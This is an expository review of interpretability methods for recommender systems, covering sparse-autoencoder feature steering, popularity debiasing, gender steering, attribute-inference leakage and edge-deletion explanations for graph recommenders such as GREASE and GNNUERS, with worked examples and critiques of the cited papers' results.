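Suppose two separately trained autoencoders both find a "new parent" feature, and the feature correctly identifies parents. The recommender might still not use it to rank products. Researchers can test this by steering, which means changing the feature's value inside the running model and seeing whether the recommendations change.

### Editing one number inside the model

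The researcher runs the recommender on a user's history and pauses it at the layer where she trained the autoencoder. The encoder turns the vector at that layer into a list of feature strengths. She changes only one strength and uses the decoder to turn the list back into a vector. She then replaces the original vector with this one, runs the rest of the model, and compares the new recommendations with the old ones.

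The shopper who was 0.7 dog owner and 0.3 new parent had the embedding (0.88, 0.24). Raising "new parent" to 0.9 gives

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.24, 0.72)

The table shows her scores for three made-up products at three values of the feature.

| Product | Product vector | "New parent" at 0 | At 0.3 (unchanged) | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog food | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.24 |
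| Cot sheets | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.35 | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| Garden hose | (0.8, −0.2) | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Changing the feature moves cot sheets from last place to second and then to first, so this recommender uses the feature. A correlation between the feature and parenthood couldn't have shown this, because it would be just as strong if every product vector were at right angles to the "new parent" direction, in which case changing the feature would affect no score.

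### Features for film and music genres

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough steering experiments, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*. They trained GPTRec, a transformer very similar to SASRec, on MovieLens-20M, a larger collection of film ratings. They also tested BERT4Rec on the same films, and GPTRec on Music4All, a set of listening histories with genre labels. The recommenders received only item identifiers. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of the first of GPTRec's three layers, which is a 64-coordinate vector for each item in a history.

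The table shows, for some of the 19 film genres, the feature whose strength at a film correlates best with whether the film belongs to that genre. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the genre in which the feature is active.

| Genre | Correlation | Sensitivity | Share of data with the genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 0.71 | 89% | 7% |
| Science fiction | 0.64 | 87% | 18% |
| Animation | 0.60 | 90% | 8% |
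| Comedy | 0.44 | 55% | 33% |
| Western | 0.44 | 58% | 2% |
| Action | 0.38 | 44% | 31% |
| Drama | 0.32 | 37% | 47% |
| Crime | 0.29 | 34% | 20% |

The average over all genres was 0.44 for the features, compared with 0.20 for the best raw coordinates. With BERT4Rec the averages were 0.29 and 0.14, and on Music4All they were 0.32 and 0.16. The music genres ranged from about 0.9 for K-pop to 0.14 for singer-songwriters. However, a raw coordinate matched pop much better than any feature did. Klenitskiy and colleagues suggest that pop is so broad that each feature captures only part of it, which may also explain the low figures for drama and crime.

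Having 2,048 candidates instead of 64 probably explains only part of the gap between features and raw coordinates, because the average correlation hardly changed as the number of features grew beyond 256.

Some features matched concepts that the genre labels don't cover, such as Japanese animation, the *Star Wars* series and 1980s films. The best features for the 20 most frequent directors had an average correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.13 for raw coordinates.

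These codes are not very sparse. At the chosen penalty, about 102 features were active at a time, more than the number of coordinates in the vector they describe. A stronger penalty reduced this to 29, but the features then matched the genres less well.

### Turning a genre up and down

Klenitskiy and colleagues steered the best feature for each of five genres: action, children's films, fantasy, science fiction and westerns. They set each feature to every whole number from −10 to 10 in turn, at the last position in every user's history, and had GPTRec recommend ten films each time. For all five, the average share of recommended films in the matching genre rose steadily with the feature's value, from close to zero at large negative values to very high at large positive ones.

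One user's original list was mostly action films and thrillers. Setting the science fiction feature to 2 added several science fiction films and kept some of the original ones. At 5, all ten films were science fiction, but many were also action films or thrillers, so the list still reflected some of the user's taste. Another user's list was entirely science fiction. Setting the feature to 0 removed some of these films, and setting it to −2 removed them all.

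For values between −2 and 2, NDCG@10 and coverage (the share of the catalogue that appears in anyone's top ten) each fell by less than 10 percent in most cases. Values above 5 or below −5 could reduce both much more. Strong suppression also does harm, because films very unlike the suppressed genre fill the empty places.

Steering also showed that one feature was mislabeled. In BERT4Rec, increasing the feature that correlated best with westerns barely changed the number of westerns recommended but greatly increased the number of war films. The feature's correlation with westerns was only 0.16, and Klenitskiy and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder had learned no useful feature for westerns.

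The autoencoder works on a separate vector for each film in a history, so these features probably describe the film at that position more than the viewer. Raising "science fiction" at the last position may therefore resemble replacing the last film she watched with a science fiction film, rather than changing her long-term taste.

### Supervised probes steer about as well

A linear probe can also supply a direction for steering. Klenitskiy and colleagues used genre labels to train a logistic regression to recognise each genre from the same vectors. They added multiples of the probe's weights to the recommender's vectors, and did the same with the directions of the sparse features. They scaled both so that equal multiples were comparable.

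The probes recognised genres much better than the sparse features, with an average correlation of 0.7 against 0.44, but they steered the recommender no better overall. The two methods had very similar effects for science fiction, action and fantasy. The probes did better for children's films, and the sparse features did better for westerns.

This is possible because correlation and steering test different parts of the autoencoder. The encoder determines when a feature is active, while the decoder supplies the direction that steering uses to change the recommendations. A feature that is inactive for half of all comedies can still have a direction that moves comedies in general up the recommendations.

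Klenitskiy and colleagues see the result as a success for sparse autoencoders, since the autoencoders match a supervised probe without using labels. That is fair, but the probe's direction comes from fitting labels that people chose, and it changes the recommendations just as effectively. Being able to steer with a feature is therefore not good evidence that the recommender organises its information around that feature.

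A probe is simpler than the autoencoder for controlling a labelled genre, and it detects the genre more reliably. The autoencoder is more useful for finding concepts that nobody has labelled.

### Making recommendations less popular

Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, wanted to stop SASRec from recommending the same popular items to everyone. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its user embeddings and looked for features related to popularity. Instead of naming features from examples, they built artificial users who had chosen only popular items and others who had chosen only unpopular ones. For each feature they computed Cohen's d, which measures how far apart the two groups are:

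d = (mean strength for popular-only users − mean strength for unpopular-only users) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here combines the spread in the two groups. If a feature averages 2.0 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, d is 1.5. Steering lowers features with a positive d and raises those with a negative d. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, an extended study, use this rule for a feature with positive d:

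new strength = old strength − α × (|d| / largest |d|) × (feature's standard deviation)

With α = 3, the feature most strongly associated with popularity falls by three standard deviations, and a feature with half that d falls by 1.5. Features with negative d rise by the same rule, with their own α.

Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025) measured the effect with the Gini index, which is 0 if the system recommends every item equally often and approaches 1 if a few items receive nearly all the recommendations. On MovieLens 1M, adjusting all 4,096 features lowered the index from 0.749 to 0.668 and reduced accuracy, measured by NDCG@10, by 5 percent. On Last.FM, the index fell from 0.586 to 0.483 and NDCG@10 fell by 3 percent. Adding random noise to the features instead, with a similar loss of accuracy, left the index at 0.739 on MovieLens and 0.588 on Last.FM. When they adjusted only 1,024 features on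 MovieLens, however, noise spread the recommendations slightly more evenly than the targeted adjustments did, but it also reduced accuracy more.

The 2026 study includes a better control, which applies the same pattern of changes, with the same weights and signs, to randomly chosen features. The table compares the three methods when the targeted features are those with d above 1 or below −1. Ahmadov and Mansoury limited the loss in NDCG@10 to 10 percent. Coverage here is the share of the catalogue that the system recommends at least five times.

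| Data | Coverage: targeted | Random features | Noise | Gini: targeted | Random features | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 56.5% | 47.9% | 47.4% | 0.670 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| BeerAdvocate | 29.4% | 24.1% | 21.3% | 0.791 | 0.844 | 0.868 |
| Yelp | 35.9% | 34.0% | 33.7% | 0.814 | 0.827 | 0.827 |

On the film and beer data, the choice of which features to change clearly matters. On Yelp, the advantage over changing random features is small, and random features did slightly better when the threshold for d was 1.5.

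When Ahmadov and Mansoury lowered only the popularity features by one standard deviation, recommendations were spread more evenly across items on all three datasets. Lowering the features for unpopular items made the spread less even. Accuracy fell earlier and more sharply when they lowered the popularity features than when they raised the features for unpopular items. This is good evidence that SASRec relies on the information in the popularity features to rank items well.

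"Popularity" may still be the wrong name for some of these features. The artificial popular-only users also watched the same blockbusters, so a feature for *Star Wars* would have a high d, and lowering it would make the recommendations less popular, even if the feature didn't represent popularity itself.

### Steering with tags written by users

In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák and colleagues used tags written by MovieLens users, such as "love story" or "David Lynch", to help choose features. They used two recommenders, Mult-VAE and ELSA. ELSA is a linear autoencoder that represents a user as the sum of the unit-length vectors of the user's items. Between each recommender's encoder and decoder, they placed a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features, at most 16 of which could be active at once.

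To link tags to features, they passed each film through the model on its own and recorded which features it activated. They then used TF-IDF scores in two ways, to find the feature whose activity is most unique to each tag and the feature that best represents that tag.

Steering mixes the chosen feature into the user's code. The researchers scale her feature strengths so that they add up to 1, and then compute

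new code = (1 − α) × scaled code + α × (chosen feature at strength 1)

If a shopper is 0.7 dog owner and 0.3 new parent, raising "gardening" with α = 0.1 would make her 0.63 dog owner, 0.27 new parent and 0.10 gardener. In one example with ELSA and α = 0.15, the user liked classic Hollywood films, musicals and film noir. Raising "Children" added *Toy Story* to her recommendations. Raising "love story" added *Titanic*, along with *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which both fit her existing taste.

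In a test over many users, gentle steering of ELSA (α = 0.1) moved recommendations towards the chosen tag while keeping them relevant. The feature most unique to a tag raised only some of the films with that tag, so the most representative feature worked better. The test was rather favourable to steering, because Spišák and colleagues steered each user's recommendations towards the tag that stood out most in the films they had hidden from the model, which gave the recommender a hint about the right answers. Steering towards an arbitrary tag would probably reduce accuracy more.

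Mult-VAE was much harder to steer than ELSA, even though, by one measure in a test of naming, its features responded more selectively to particular tags. Choosing the most representative feature for each tag failed completely, because this picked the same features for many tags. Choosing the most unique one helped, but the results were still worse than ELSA's.

### What a changed list proves

All three research groups changed recommendations by changing features, and so did Arviv and colleagues when they edited Bob Dylan's embedding. But a recommender can respond to a change that never happens in normal use. Suppose the parenthood coordinate in the Gus example were 0 for every user. Setting it to 1 for Gus would still make the recommender favour *The Lion King* over *Scarface*, even though that coordinate had never affected anyone's rankings.

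Setting an active feature to zero is a better test of whether the model uses it, because this removes something the model computed for that user. When the second GPTRec user's science fiction feature was set to zero, some of his science fiction recommendations disappeared, so the model had probably been relying on that feature. In Ahmadov and Mansoury's 2025 study, switching off popularity features spread recommendations more evenly across items, and switching off features for unpopular items made them less even.

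Setting a feature to more extreme values gives weaker evidence. In GPTRec, a value of 5 for the science fiction feature is higher than almost any that occurs naturally, and negative values never occur because the encoder sets them to zero. The later layers were not trained on such vectors, so their response may reveal little about how they normally process a fan of science fiction.

The popularity study has a similar problem. Ahmadov and Mansoury plotted the feature strengths of real, steered and artificial users on a two-dimensional map, and measured how far one group's points would have to move, on average, to match another's. On MovieLens with α = 3, the artificial users who watched only popular films were 1.53 from the real users and 5.92 from the steered ones, so the steered users were at least 4.39 from the real ones. The steered users were closer, at 3.42, to the artificial users who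 watched only unpopular films. This suggests that strong steering made real users' feature strengths look more like those of deliberately unrealistic users than like their original ones, although the comparison is rough because a two-dimensional map distorts distances.

The autoencoder also changes the recommendations before anyone edits a feature, because its reconstruction is imperfect. In GPTRec this effect was small, with NDCG@10 falling from 0.100 to 0.098. In ELSA, reconstructing the embeddings from eight active features kept only 87 percent of the original NDCG@20, and 32 features kept 94 percent. A fair comparison is therefore between the steered list and the list from the unedited reconstruction. Another solution is to leave the original vector in place and add only the intended change:

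new vector = original vector + (new strength − old strength) × feature direction

Adding a feature's direction to the original vector keeps whatever information the autoencoder failed to capture. Klenitskiy and colleagues did this with both feature and probe directions when they compared the two.

Finally, changing the feature for one genre can also affect related genres. Raising the fantasy feature in GPTRec also raised the share of adventure films, and raising the children's feature lowered the shares of drama, thrillers and crime films. Part of this may come from the labels, since many films are labelled both fantasy and adventure. Counting only adventure films that aren't also fantasy would show how much the feature affects adventure itself. Animation and children's films had the same best feature, so a rise in both can't show which genre the feature should be named after.

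### Steering gender

None of these experiments shows that a recommender uses a person's gender or age. Genres, tags and popularity are attributes of items, and the "gender" features that Alfasi and colleagues changed turned out to represent tastes for women's clothing.

In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) come closer, though with a different kind of recommender. They gave language models a user's favourite items and asked for ten recommendations. Each prompt had two versions, identical except that one included "The user is a woman" and the other "The user is a man". They measured how much the model's internal vectors differed between the two versions, and how much the two lists of recommendations differed, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common.

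Lu and colleagues then subtracted the average internal vector for "man" from the one for "woman" and projected the resulting direction out of the model's five most gender-sensitive layers, the same way a probe's direction is removed. If this direction made the two lists differ, removing it should have made them more alike. The table shows the three conditions they measured. Their comparison includes three others, but the post-steering figures for those are estimates.

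| Model and data | Internal difference before | After | List difference before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MovieLens | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Goodreads books | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-32B, MovieLens | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.359 | 0.764 |

The internal differences shrank, as expected, because the procedure is designed to remove the average difference between the two prompts. But the lists became less alike in every case. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between fairness inside the model and fairness in its output. The projection may instead have disturbed the models enough to make their lists less stable in general. Projecting out a random direction of similar importance could help distinguish between these explanations.

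The original differences between the lists suggest that the models use gender when someone states it. But language models can also react to small changes in wording that have nothing to do with the user. Llama-3-8B's lists differed by 0.620 between a person "in their 20s" and one "in their 50s", but by 0.469 between "a 25-year-old" and "a 55-year-old". The models also received the attribute in the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether a recommender uses a gender that it could only infer from behaviour.

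*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) found a related problem in a search model that matches queries with documents. It steered the model's embeddings along directions built from gendered pairs of texts. Steering in either direction reduced the difference in scores between male and female versions, whereas a true gender control should favour one version when turned up and the other when turned down. The paper also warns that steering the attention heads it identified could affect how the model matches search terms, because the same heads carry information about both gender and search terms.

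Ahmadov and Mansoury suggest using artificial users to find gender features in the same way as popularity features. This would be harder because, although the log shows which items are popular, it doesn't define what a purely male history would contain. If the artificial men watched only war films, for example, the method would mostly find features for war films.

A better starting point would be real users whose gender is known. A researcher could match men and women with similar genre histories, find the features that still differ between them, and swap those features' values within their natural range. As a control, the researcher could swap random features that are active equally often. If the recommendations changed more than in the control, the recommender would be using something that differs between men and women, although this might still be a taste that the genre labels don't capture.

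## Tracing a graph recommender's output to past interactions

Graph recommenders compute a user's embedding from a network whose links, called edges, are recorded purchases, plays or ratings. A researcher can delete some edges and run the recommender again to see which ones a recommendation depended on. This experiment doesn't require naming any features, because each edge already has a plain meaning, such as "this customer bought these nappies".

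### How other buyers' vectors reach a user

In each round of message passing, LightGCN computes a user's new vector from the vectors of her items:

new vector of user u = sum over her items i of (vector of i) / (√nᵤ √nᵢ)

Here nᵤ is the number of items she chose, and nᵢ is the number of users who chose item i. Items follow the same rule with the roles reversed. After two rounds, her vector depends on everyone who shares an item with her. Applying the rule twice gives the weight of another user's starting vector in her second-round vector:

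weight of user v = 1/√(nᵤ nᵥ) × (sum of 1/nᵢ over the items they share)

A rarely bought item therefore ties two customers together much more than a bestseller does. Suppose one customer has bought four items and another has bought nine. If they share an item that five people bought, the second customer's weight in the first customer's vector is 1/6 × 1/5, or 0.033. If the shared item has 1,000 buyers, the weight is 0.00017. The bestseller still affects the first customer's vector, but it adds something close to an average over all customers, which reveals little about her.

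He et al. found that weighting the starting vector and the vectors from later rounds equally generally works well. With three rounds, each of the four vectors gets a weight of one quarter.

A simpler case with plain averages shows how an attribute can travel along the edges. Suppose one coordinate starts at 1 for parents, −1 for non-parents and 0 for a customer who has disclosed nothing. She has bought two products, and each has four other buyers, of whom three are parents and one is not. Each product's value becomes

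(0 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 5 = 0.4

and hers becomes the average of the two products, which is also 0.4. LightGCN's weights give the same second-round value if every buyer has bought exactly two products. Another customer who disclosed nothing, but whose products each sold to one parent and three non-parents, would end up at −0.4. Anyone who sees both values can guess which of the two is more likely to be a parent.

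This example assumes that the company enters the attribute for customers who disclosed it. Basic LightGCN learns only from choices. Message passing can therefore make a "parent" pattern clearer by averaging over many similar customers, but it can't add facts that are missing from the log.

### Measuring the leak

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*, tested a graph recommender that received its users' gender, age group and occupation as inputs. They used data on the 943 users in MovieLens 100K. Their attacker was a neural network trained on 80 percent of the users. Its inputs were the films a user had rated and the films the system recommended to that user. The table shows the attacker's scores with five recommended films per user. BPR is the ranking method that Resheff and colleagues used, and GERAI is a graph recommender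 that Zhang and colleagues designed to resist the attack.

| Recommender | Gender | Age (3 groups) | Occupation (21) | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 0.810 | 0.693 | 0.276 | 0.228 |
| Graph recommender | 0.851 | 0.697 | 0.277 | 0.247 |
| GERAI | 0.760 | 0.677 | 0.260 | 0.217 |

Zhang and colleagues call these F1 scores but don't explain how they average them over groups. In another test with other attackers, nearly all the scores are whole multiples of 1/189, and 189 is a fifth of the users. So the measure is probably plain accuracy, and always guessing "man" would score about 0.71.

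With lists of 5 to 30 films, the attacker's gender score was 4 to 10 points higher for the graph recommender than for BPR. The difference was smaller for age and inconsistent for occupation. Of four other classifiers used as attackers, only a Gaussian process predicted gender much better from the graph recommender's output than from BPR's (0.810 against 0.672). The other three scored within two points of their results for BPR.

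These results provide little evidence about leakage through neighbours. The graph recommender received each user's own gender, which could have shaped their recommendations without other people's data. The attacker also saw the user's full history, which reveals a good deal on its own.

Comparisons of models that weren't given user attributes suggest that message passing doesn't generally make embeddings more revealing. On two of the three datasets in Feng and colleagues' removal experiments, LightGCN's unprotected embeddings revealed less about gender than those of two neural factorisation models. A direct test would be to give the model the gender of half the users and check whether the other half's gender became easier to predict than when no one's gender was given.

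GERAI adds noise to the user attributes before they reach the recommender, and to the function that training minimises. Noise in the attributes alone lowered the attack's gender score from 0.851 to 0.788, noise in training alone lowered it to 0.791, and both together lowered it to 0.760. The method also has a mathematical guarantee, called local differential privacy, that a given noisy record is at most e^ε times as likely for one person as for another. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 20 for the attributes, which allows a factor of about 485 million, so the attack scores are better evidence of protection than the guarantee.

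### Learning a mask over the edges

*GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced a widely used method for graph networks in general that looks for the edges behind a particular output. Embeddings and attacks don't identify these edges. The method gives every edge near the prediction a mask value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the message along that edge by this value, so 1 leaves the message unchanged and 0 removes it. Gradient descent adjusts the mask while the trained network stays frozen.

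The goal is a small part of the graph that carries as much information as possible about the network's original prediction, Y. In the notation of information theory, the method maximises

H(Y) − H(Y | masked graph)

where H measures uncertainty. The mask can't change H(Y), so in practice the method minimises

−log P(original prediction | masked graph) + size penalty + penalty for intermediate values

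The size penalty grows with the sum of the mask values. The other penalty pushes each value towards 0 or 1, so that each edge is clearly in or out of the explanation. If four edges end with mask values of 0.95, 0.90, 0.08 and 0.03, and the network still produces its original output, the first two edges are the explanation.

The method explains a predicted class, such as the type of a molecule. An item's place in a list, however, also depends on the scores of all the other items, and deleting an edge can change those too. Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2022), in *GREASE*, give this as one reason to design a separate method for recommenders. They also object that most earlier methods require the user to choose the size of the explanation in advance.

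### Enough to recommend, or needed to recommend

GREASE produces two kinds of explanation for an item in a user's list. A factual explanation is a small set of edges that is enough to put the item there, and a counterfactual explanation is a small set whose removal takes the item off the list.

Suppose a customer's score for cot sheets is the sum of 0.5 from buying nappies, 0.5 from buying wipes and 0.1 from buying a camping stove. The table compares two cut-offs for the list, assuming the other products' scores stay the same.

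| Purchases kept | Score | On the list at 0.4 | On the list at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.1 | yes | yes |
| Nappies and wipes | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Nappies and stove | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Wipes and stove | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Nappies | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Wipes | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Stove | 0.1 | no | no |

With a cut-off of 0.4, buying either nappies or wipes is enough to put cot sheets on the list, so cot sheets drop off the list only if both purchases are removed. With a cut-off of 0.8, both purchases are necessary, so removing either one takes cot sheets off. "Because you bought nappies" and "if you hadn't bought nappies, you wouldn't have seen this" are therefore different claims, and one can be true when the other is false.

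For a counterfactual explanation, GREASE starts with all edges within two steps of the user or the item and minimises

score × max(0, score − lowest score on the list + 0.05) + β × (change in the edges)

The first term becomes zero once the item has fallen far enough below the list, and β sets how heavily each change is penalized. Over 200 steps, the search rounds the mask to zeros and ones, checks whether the item has left the list, and keeps the smallest change that removes it.

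For a factual explanation, the method starts by removing all the user's and the item's edges, and it reverses the sign of the first term so that a higher score is better. As printed, the formula for this case can't guide the search if the item starts more than 0.05 below the cut-off, because the max term is then zero. Chen and colleagues still report many successful factual explanations, so their program may differ from the formula.

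They tested GREASE on LightGCN and on NGCF, the earlier graph model that LightGCN simplifies, using Last.FM and Yelp data. The table gives the results for LightGCN's top ten. PersonalRank is a simple alternative that uses a variant of Google's PageRank to rank users and items by their importance to the user, and changes the edges of the highest-ranked ones first.

| Data | Method | Counterfactual success | Edges | Factual success | Edges |
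|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last.FM | GREASE | 89% | 3.8 | 69% | 6.2 |
| Last.FM | PersonalRank | 79% | 4.6 | 58% | 6.7 |
| Last.FM | Random edges | 19% | 5.0 | 11% | 8.5 |
| Yelp | GREASE | 91% | 3.3 | 70% | 6.4 |
| Yelp | PersonalRank | 82% | 4.8 | 61% | 6.9 |
| Yelp | Random edges | 21% | 5.4 | 16% | 7.4 |

GREASE does better than the alternatives and changes fewer edges. PersonalRank comes fairly close without learning a mask, so much of GREASE's success may come from choosing edges near important users and items. Deleting about five random edges removes the item from the top ten in roughly a fifth of cases, which suggests that many top-ten items are easily displaced.

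Some of the reported figures can't be right. In the top-ten test on Last.FM, each alternative has the same results for LightGCN as for NGCF, although these are different recommenders. The text also gives a 21 percent advantage over PersonalRank for counterfactual explanations on Last.FM, but the largest in the tables is about 14 percent.

A more serious problem is that GREASE searches a surrogate instead of the recommender itself. The surrogate is a second graph network, trained to reproduce the recommender's embeddings near the user and the item. GREASE also checks its explanations against the surrogate, so an explanation can pass and still fail in LightGCN. The surrogate's two layers reach only two steps through the interaction graph, while the recommenders use three. Chen and colleagues don't report how closely the surrogate matches the recommender. They also describe GREASE as needing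 only the recommender's predicted ratings, but training the surrogate requires the embeddings, which an outsider wouldn't have.

### Edges behind a gap between groups

*GNNUERS* (Medda, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) applies edge deletion to a whole population of users. The method starts with a trained graph recommender that serves one demographic group better than another, and searches for past interactions whose removal makes its recommendations fairer. Each interaction has a mask value that determines whether its edge is removed. The method updates these values until the trained model serves the groups more equally, and the removed edges are the explanation of the original gap.

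*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) classes this as a model-level explanation because a gap between groups is a property of the system, not of one recommendation. The review describes the goal as finding the smallest set of edges whose removal reduces unfairness to an acceptable level.

The gap can shrink without anyone getting better recommendations. If men have an NDCG of 0.050 and women 0.045, deleting edges can close the gap by lowering the men's score to 0.045, which doesn't help women. Readers therefore need both groups' scores to interpret the result. The method also uses gender labels to compute the gap, so finding edges whose deletion narrows it doesn't show that the embeddings encode gender. Women could get worse recommendations just because they have rated fewer films.

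Other model-level methods generate new graphs instead of deleting edges. *XInsight* (Laird, Madushanka and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator that adds nodes and edges one at a time, and rewards it when the network under study assigns the resulting graph to a chosen class. The paper tests this method on molecules and artificial graphs. For a classifier of compounds that cause mutations, the generated molecules clustered by how easily they dissolve in fat, which correlates with causing mutations. For a recommender, the equivalent would be to generate purchase histories that a probe labels "parent".

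Experts can also inspect the graph directly. Brumar, Appleby and colleagues (2023) built RekomGNN, a visual tool for engineers who check the datasets and workbooks that a graph network recommends to data analysts. Engineers can compare recommended items by type, features and distance in the graph, and score their quality. The tool helps them judge recommendations, but not establish which edges caused them.

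### What a set of purchases reveals about a person

GREASE might explain a recommendation for cot sheets by listing the user's past purchases of nappies and wipes. Anyone can check those purchases against the log, and no language model has to invent a label. But a childminder with the same purchases would get the same explanation, so a reader who concludes that the user is a new parent is still guessing.

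An explanation can also include other people's purchases. GREASE searches all edges within two steps, so it may find that the cot sheet recommendation depends on a stranger having bought both nappies and cot sheets. Chen and colleagues want to offer users sentences such as "You have been recommended item X because you have interacted with Y", but this would be wrong if the important edge belongs to someone else. Naming the stranger's purchase instead could violate that person's privacy.

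### Asking which purchases carry an attribute

A researcher could use a probe to trace a user attribute, such as parenthood, to edges in the graph. They would train the probe to predict parenthood from the embeddings, freeze it, and look for the edges whose deletion most reduces its predicted probability of "parent". GREASE's search could do this with one major change, replacing the item's score with the probe's.

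Suppose the customer with two baby products also buys a kettle. The kettle's buyers include as many parents as non-parents, so its average is 0 and her value falls to (0.4 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or about 0.27. The next table uses a probe with a weight of 3 and a constant of 0.

| Purchases kept | Her value | Probability of "parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Nappies, wipes and kettle | 0.27 | 69% |
| Nappies and kettle | 0.20 | 65% |
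| Nappies and wipes | 0.40 | 77% |
| Kettle | 0.00 | 50% |

Deleting the wipes lowers her probability of "parent" a little, and deleting both baby products removes all evidence of parenthood. Deleting the kettle raises the probability, because the kettle had diluted the effect of her other purchases. If one of the other parents had never bought the nappies, the nappies' average would be 0.25 instead of 0.40, and her probability would fall too. She can't prevent inferences from other people's purchases by editing her own history.

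LightGCN allows a more exact calculation, because it only scales and adds starting vectors, and a linear probe does the same with coordinates. For a probe with weights w and a user embedding p,

w·p = sum over all users and items a of (weight of a in p) × (w · starting vector of a)

This divides the probe's score into exact contributions from her own starting vector and from every other user and item, without a search. It doesn't divide the score among edges, because a message from another customer has to cross at least two edges.

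Such an analysis would need at least two controls. Deleting random edges of similar popularity would show how much any comparable deletion changes the probe's prediction. The researcher would also have to check that the probe works for real users with as few purchases as the edited users, because it may be unreliable on embeddings unlike those it was trained on.

The result would show which purchases carry information about parenthood, but not whether the recommender uses that information. Showing that it does would also require the same deletions to change the recommendations in a way that depends on the parenthood direction. Neither GREASE, which explains an item's place in a list, nor GNNUERS, which explains a gap between groups, performs this analysis, and it isn't clear whether anyone has tried it.

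### Competing explanations and unfamiliar graphs

With a cut-off of 0.8, removing either the nappies or the wipes takes cot sheets off the list. Both explanations are true and equally small, but a program that returns only one makes the other purchase look irrelevant. It's easy to list every minimal set for three purchases, but a typical Last.FM user in GREASE's data has about 43 interactions. There are more than 12,000 ways to choose three of those, not counting other people's edges.

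When two edges are interchangeable, the starting values of the mask can decide which one the search keeps. A search that starts from random values may therefore return nappies in one run and wipes in the next. GREASE starts from a fixed mask, but its surrogate is a trained network that could differ each time it is trained. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiments five times with a new sample of users each time, so their standard deviations don't show whether the same recommendation would get the same explanation twice. Running the search several times per recommendation and reporting how often each edge appears would show this.

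Deletion can also create users unlike any in the training data. Chen and colleagues trained on 80 percent of the interactions, or about 34 per Last.FM user, but a factual explanation keeps only about six edges. LightGCN divides each message by √nᵤ, where nᵤ is the number of items in the user's history, so shrinking a history from 34 items to 6 makes each remaining message 2.4 times as strong. The output may depend as much on the length of the history as on which items remain. Counterfactual explanations are less affected because they delete only three or four edges from the full neighbourhood, but removing one of a user's four purchases still strengthens the messages from the other three by 15 percent.

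Deleting an edge after training also doesn't undo its effect on training. If a customer bought nappies, training has already moved her starting vector towards products that go with nappies. In *How Expressive are Graph Neural Networks in Recommendation?*, Cai, Xia and colleagues (2023) prove a result that helps to separate this effect from the edge's effect on message passing. If a message-passing network doesn't carry over a node's own vector from round to round, two users with exactly the same items get identical vectors after every round, even if their starting vectors differed. LightGCN still gives them different final embeddings, but only because it adds their starting vectors back in at the end, and deleting edges doesn't change those vectors.

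GREASE therefore shows what the trained model would recommend if the edge were missing from its graph. A user who reads "if you had not bought nappies" probably wants to know instead what the system would have recommended if the purchase had never happened. Finding that out requires retraining the recommender without the purchase.

### Deleting data and retraining

Retraining for every edge takes a lot of computation, so Salmeron and Arévalo delete larger pieces of the interaction log in *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems* (2026). They sort users and items into groups with similar patterns of interaction. With 12 groups of each, the log divides into 144 blocks. One block might contain all the ratings that one group of users gave one group of films. They remove one block at a time, retrain the recommender and measure the change. The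 method works for any kind of recommender, but they tested it on matrix factorisation and NCF, not on graph models.

On a small subset of the data, 36 block deletions took 114 seconds, while 830 single-unit deletions took 2,203 seconds. The full set of 144 retrainings took a little over two hours on a computer without a graphics processor.

On MovieLens 100K, NDCG@10 was 0.110, and removing a block lowered it by 0.004 on average. Removing the most useful block lowered it by 0.015, while removing the most harmful one raised it by 0.007. The top-ten lists changed much more. Removing a single block replaced 36 to 50 percent of the films in them, depending on the block.

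Much of this change may occur regardless of what the blocks contain. Blocks made from random groups of users and films changed 43 percent of the recommendations, the same share as the carefully constructed blocks. Small changes to the training data may lead to a different set of roughly equally good lists. To measure this, a researcher could retrain on the complete data with a different random start and count how many recommended films change.

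Salmeron and Arévalo repeated the analysis with three random seeds, and the estimated effects of all the blocks were identical each time. This suggests that the seeds had no effect on training, in which case the test can't show that the results are stable. The results varied considerably in their other checks. When they used 6, 8, 12 or 16 groups, the correlations between the estimated effects ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, and the ten most influential blocks overlapped by at most 18 percent. Some of this variation is unavoidable, because blocks from different groupings contain different users and films.

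The results also depend on how the model is retrained. To save time, the researchers usually continued training from the original NCF model, which may preserve some influence of the deleted data. They checked six influential blocks by training from scratch. The effect on hit rate had the same direction under both methods for all six blocks, but the effect on NDCG did so for only three, so a block could seem to help the recommender under one method and harm it under the other.

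They also name the same most helpful and most harmful blocks for NCF on MovieLens as for NCF on Amazon. Group numbers are arbitrary and the two datasets have no users or items in common, so this is more likely a copying error than a finding.

Retraining better matches what users mean by "if I hadn't bought this", but a block is too coarse to explain one person's recommendation. Blocks also bring back the naming problem that single edges avoid, since someone has to work out what the users in group 6 share and what the films in group 3 share. To check the two approaches against each other on a small scale, a researcher could take a few dozen of GREASE's counterfactual explanations, retrain LightGCN without the three or four edges in each, and count how often the item still leaves the list. Retraining without the same number of randomly chosen edges would provide the baseline.

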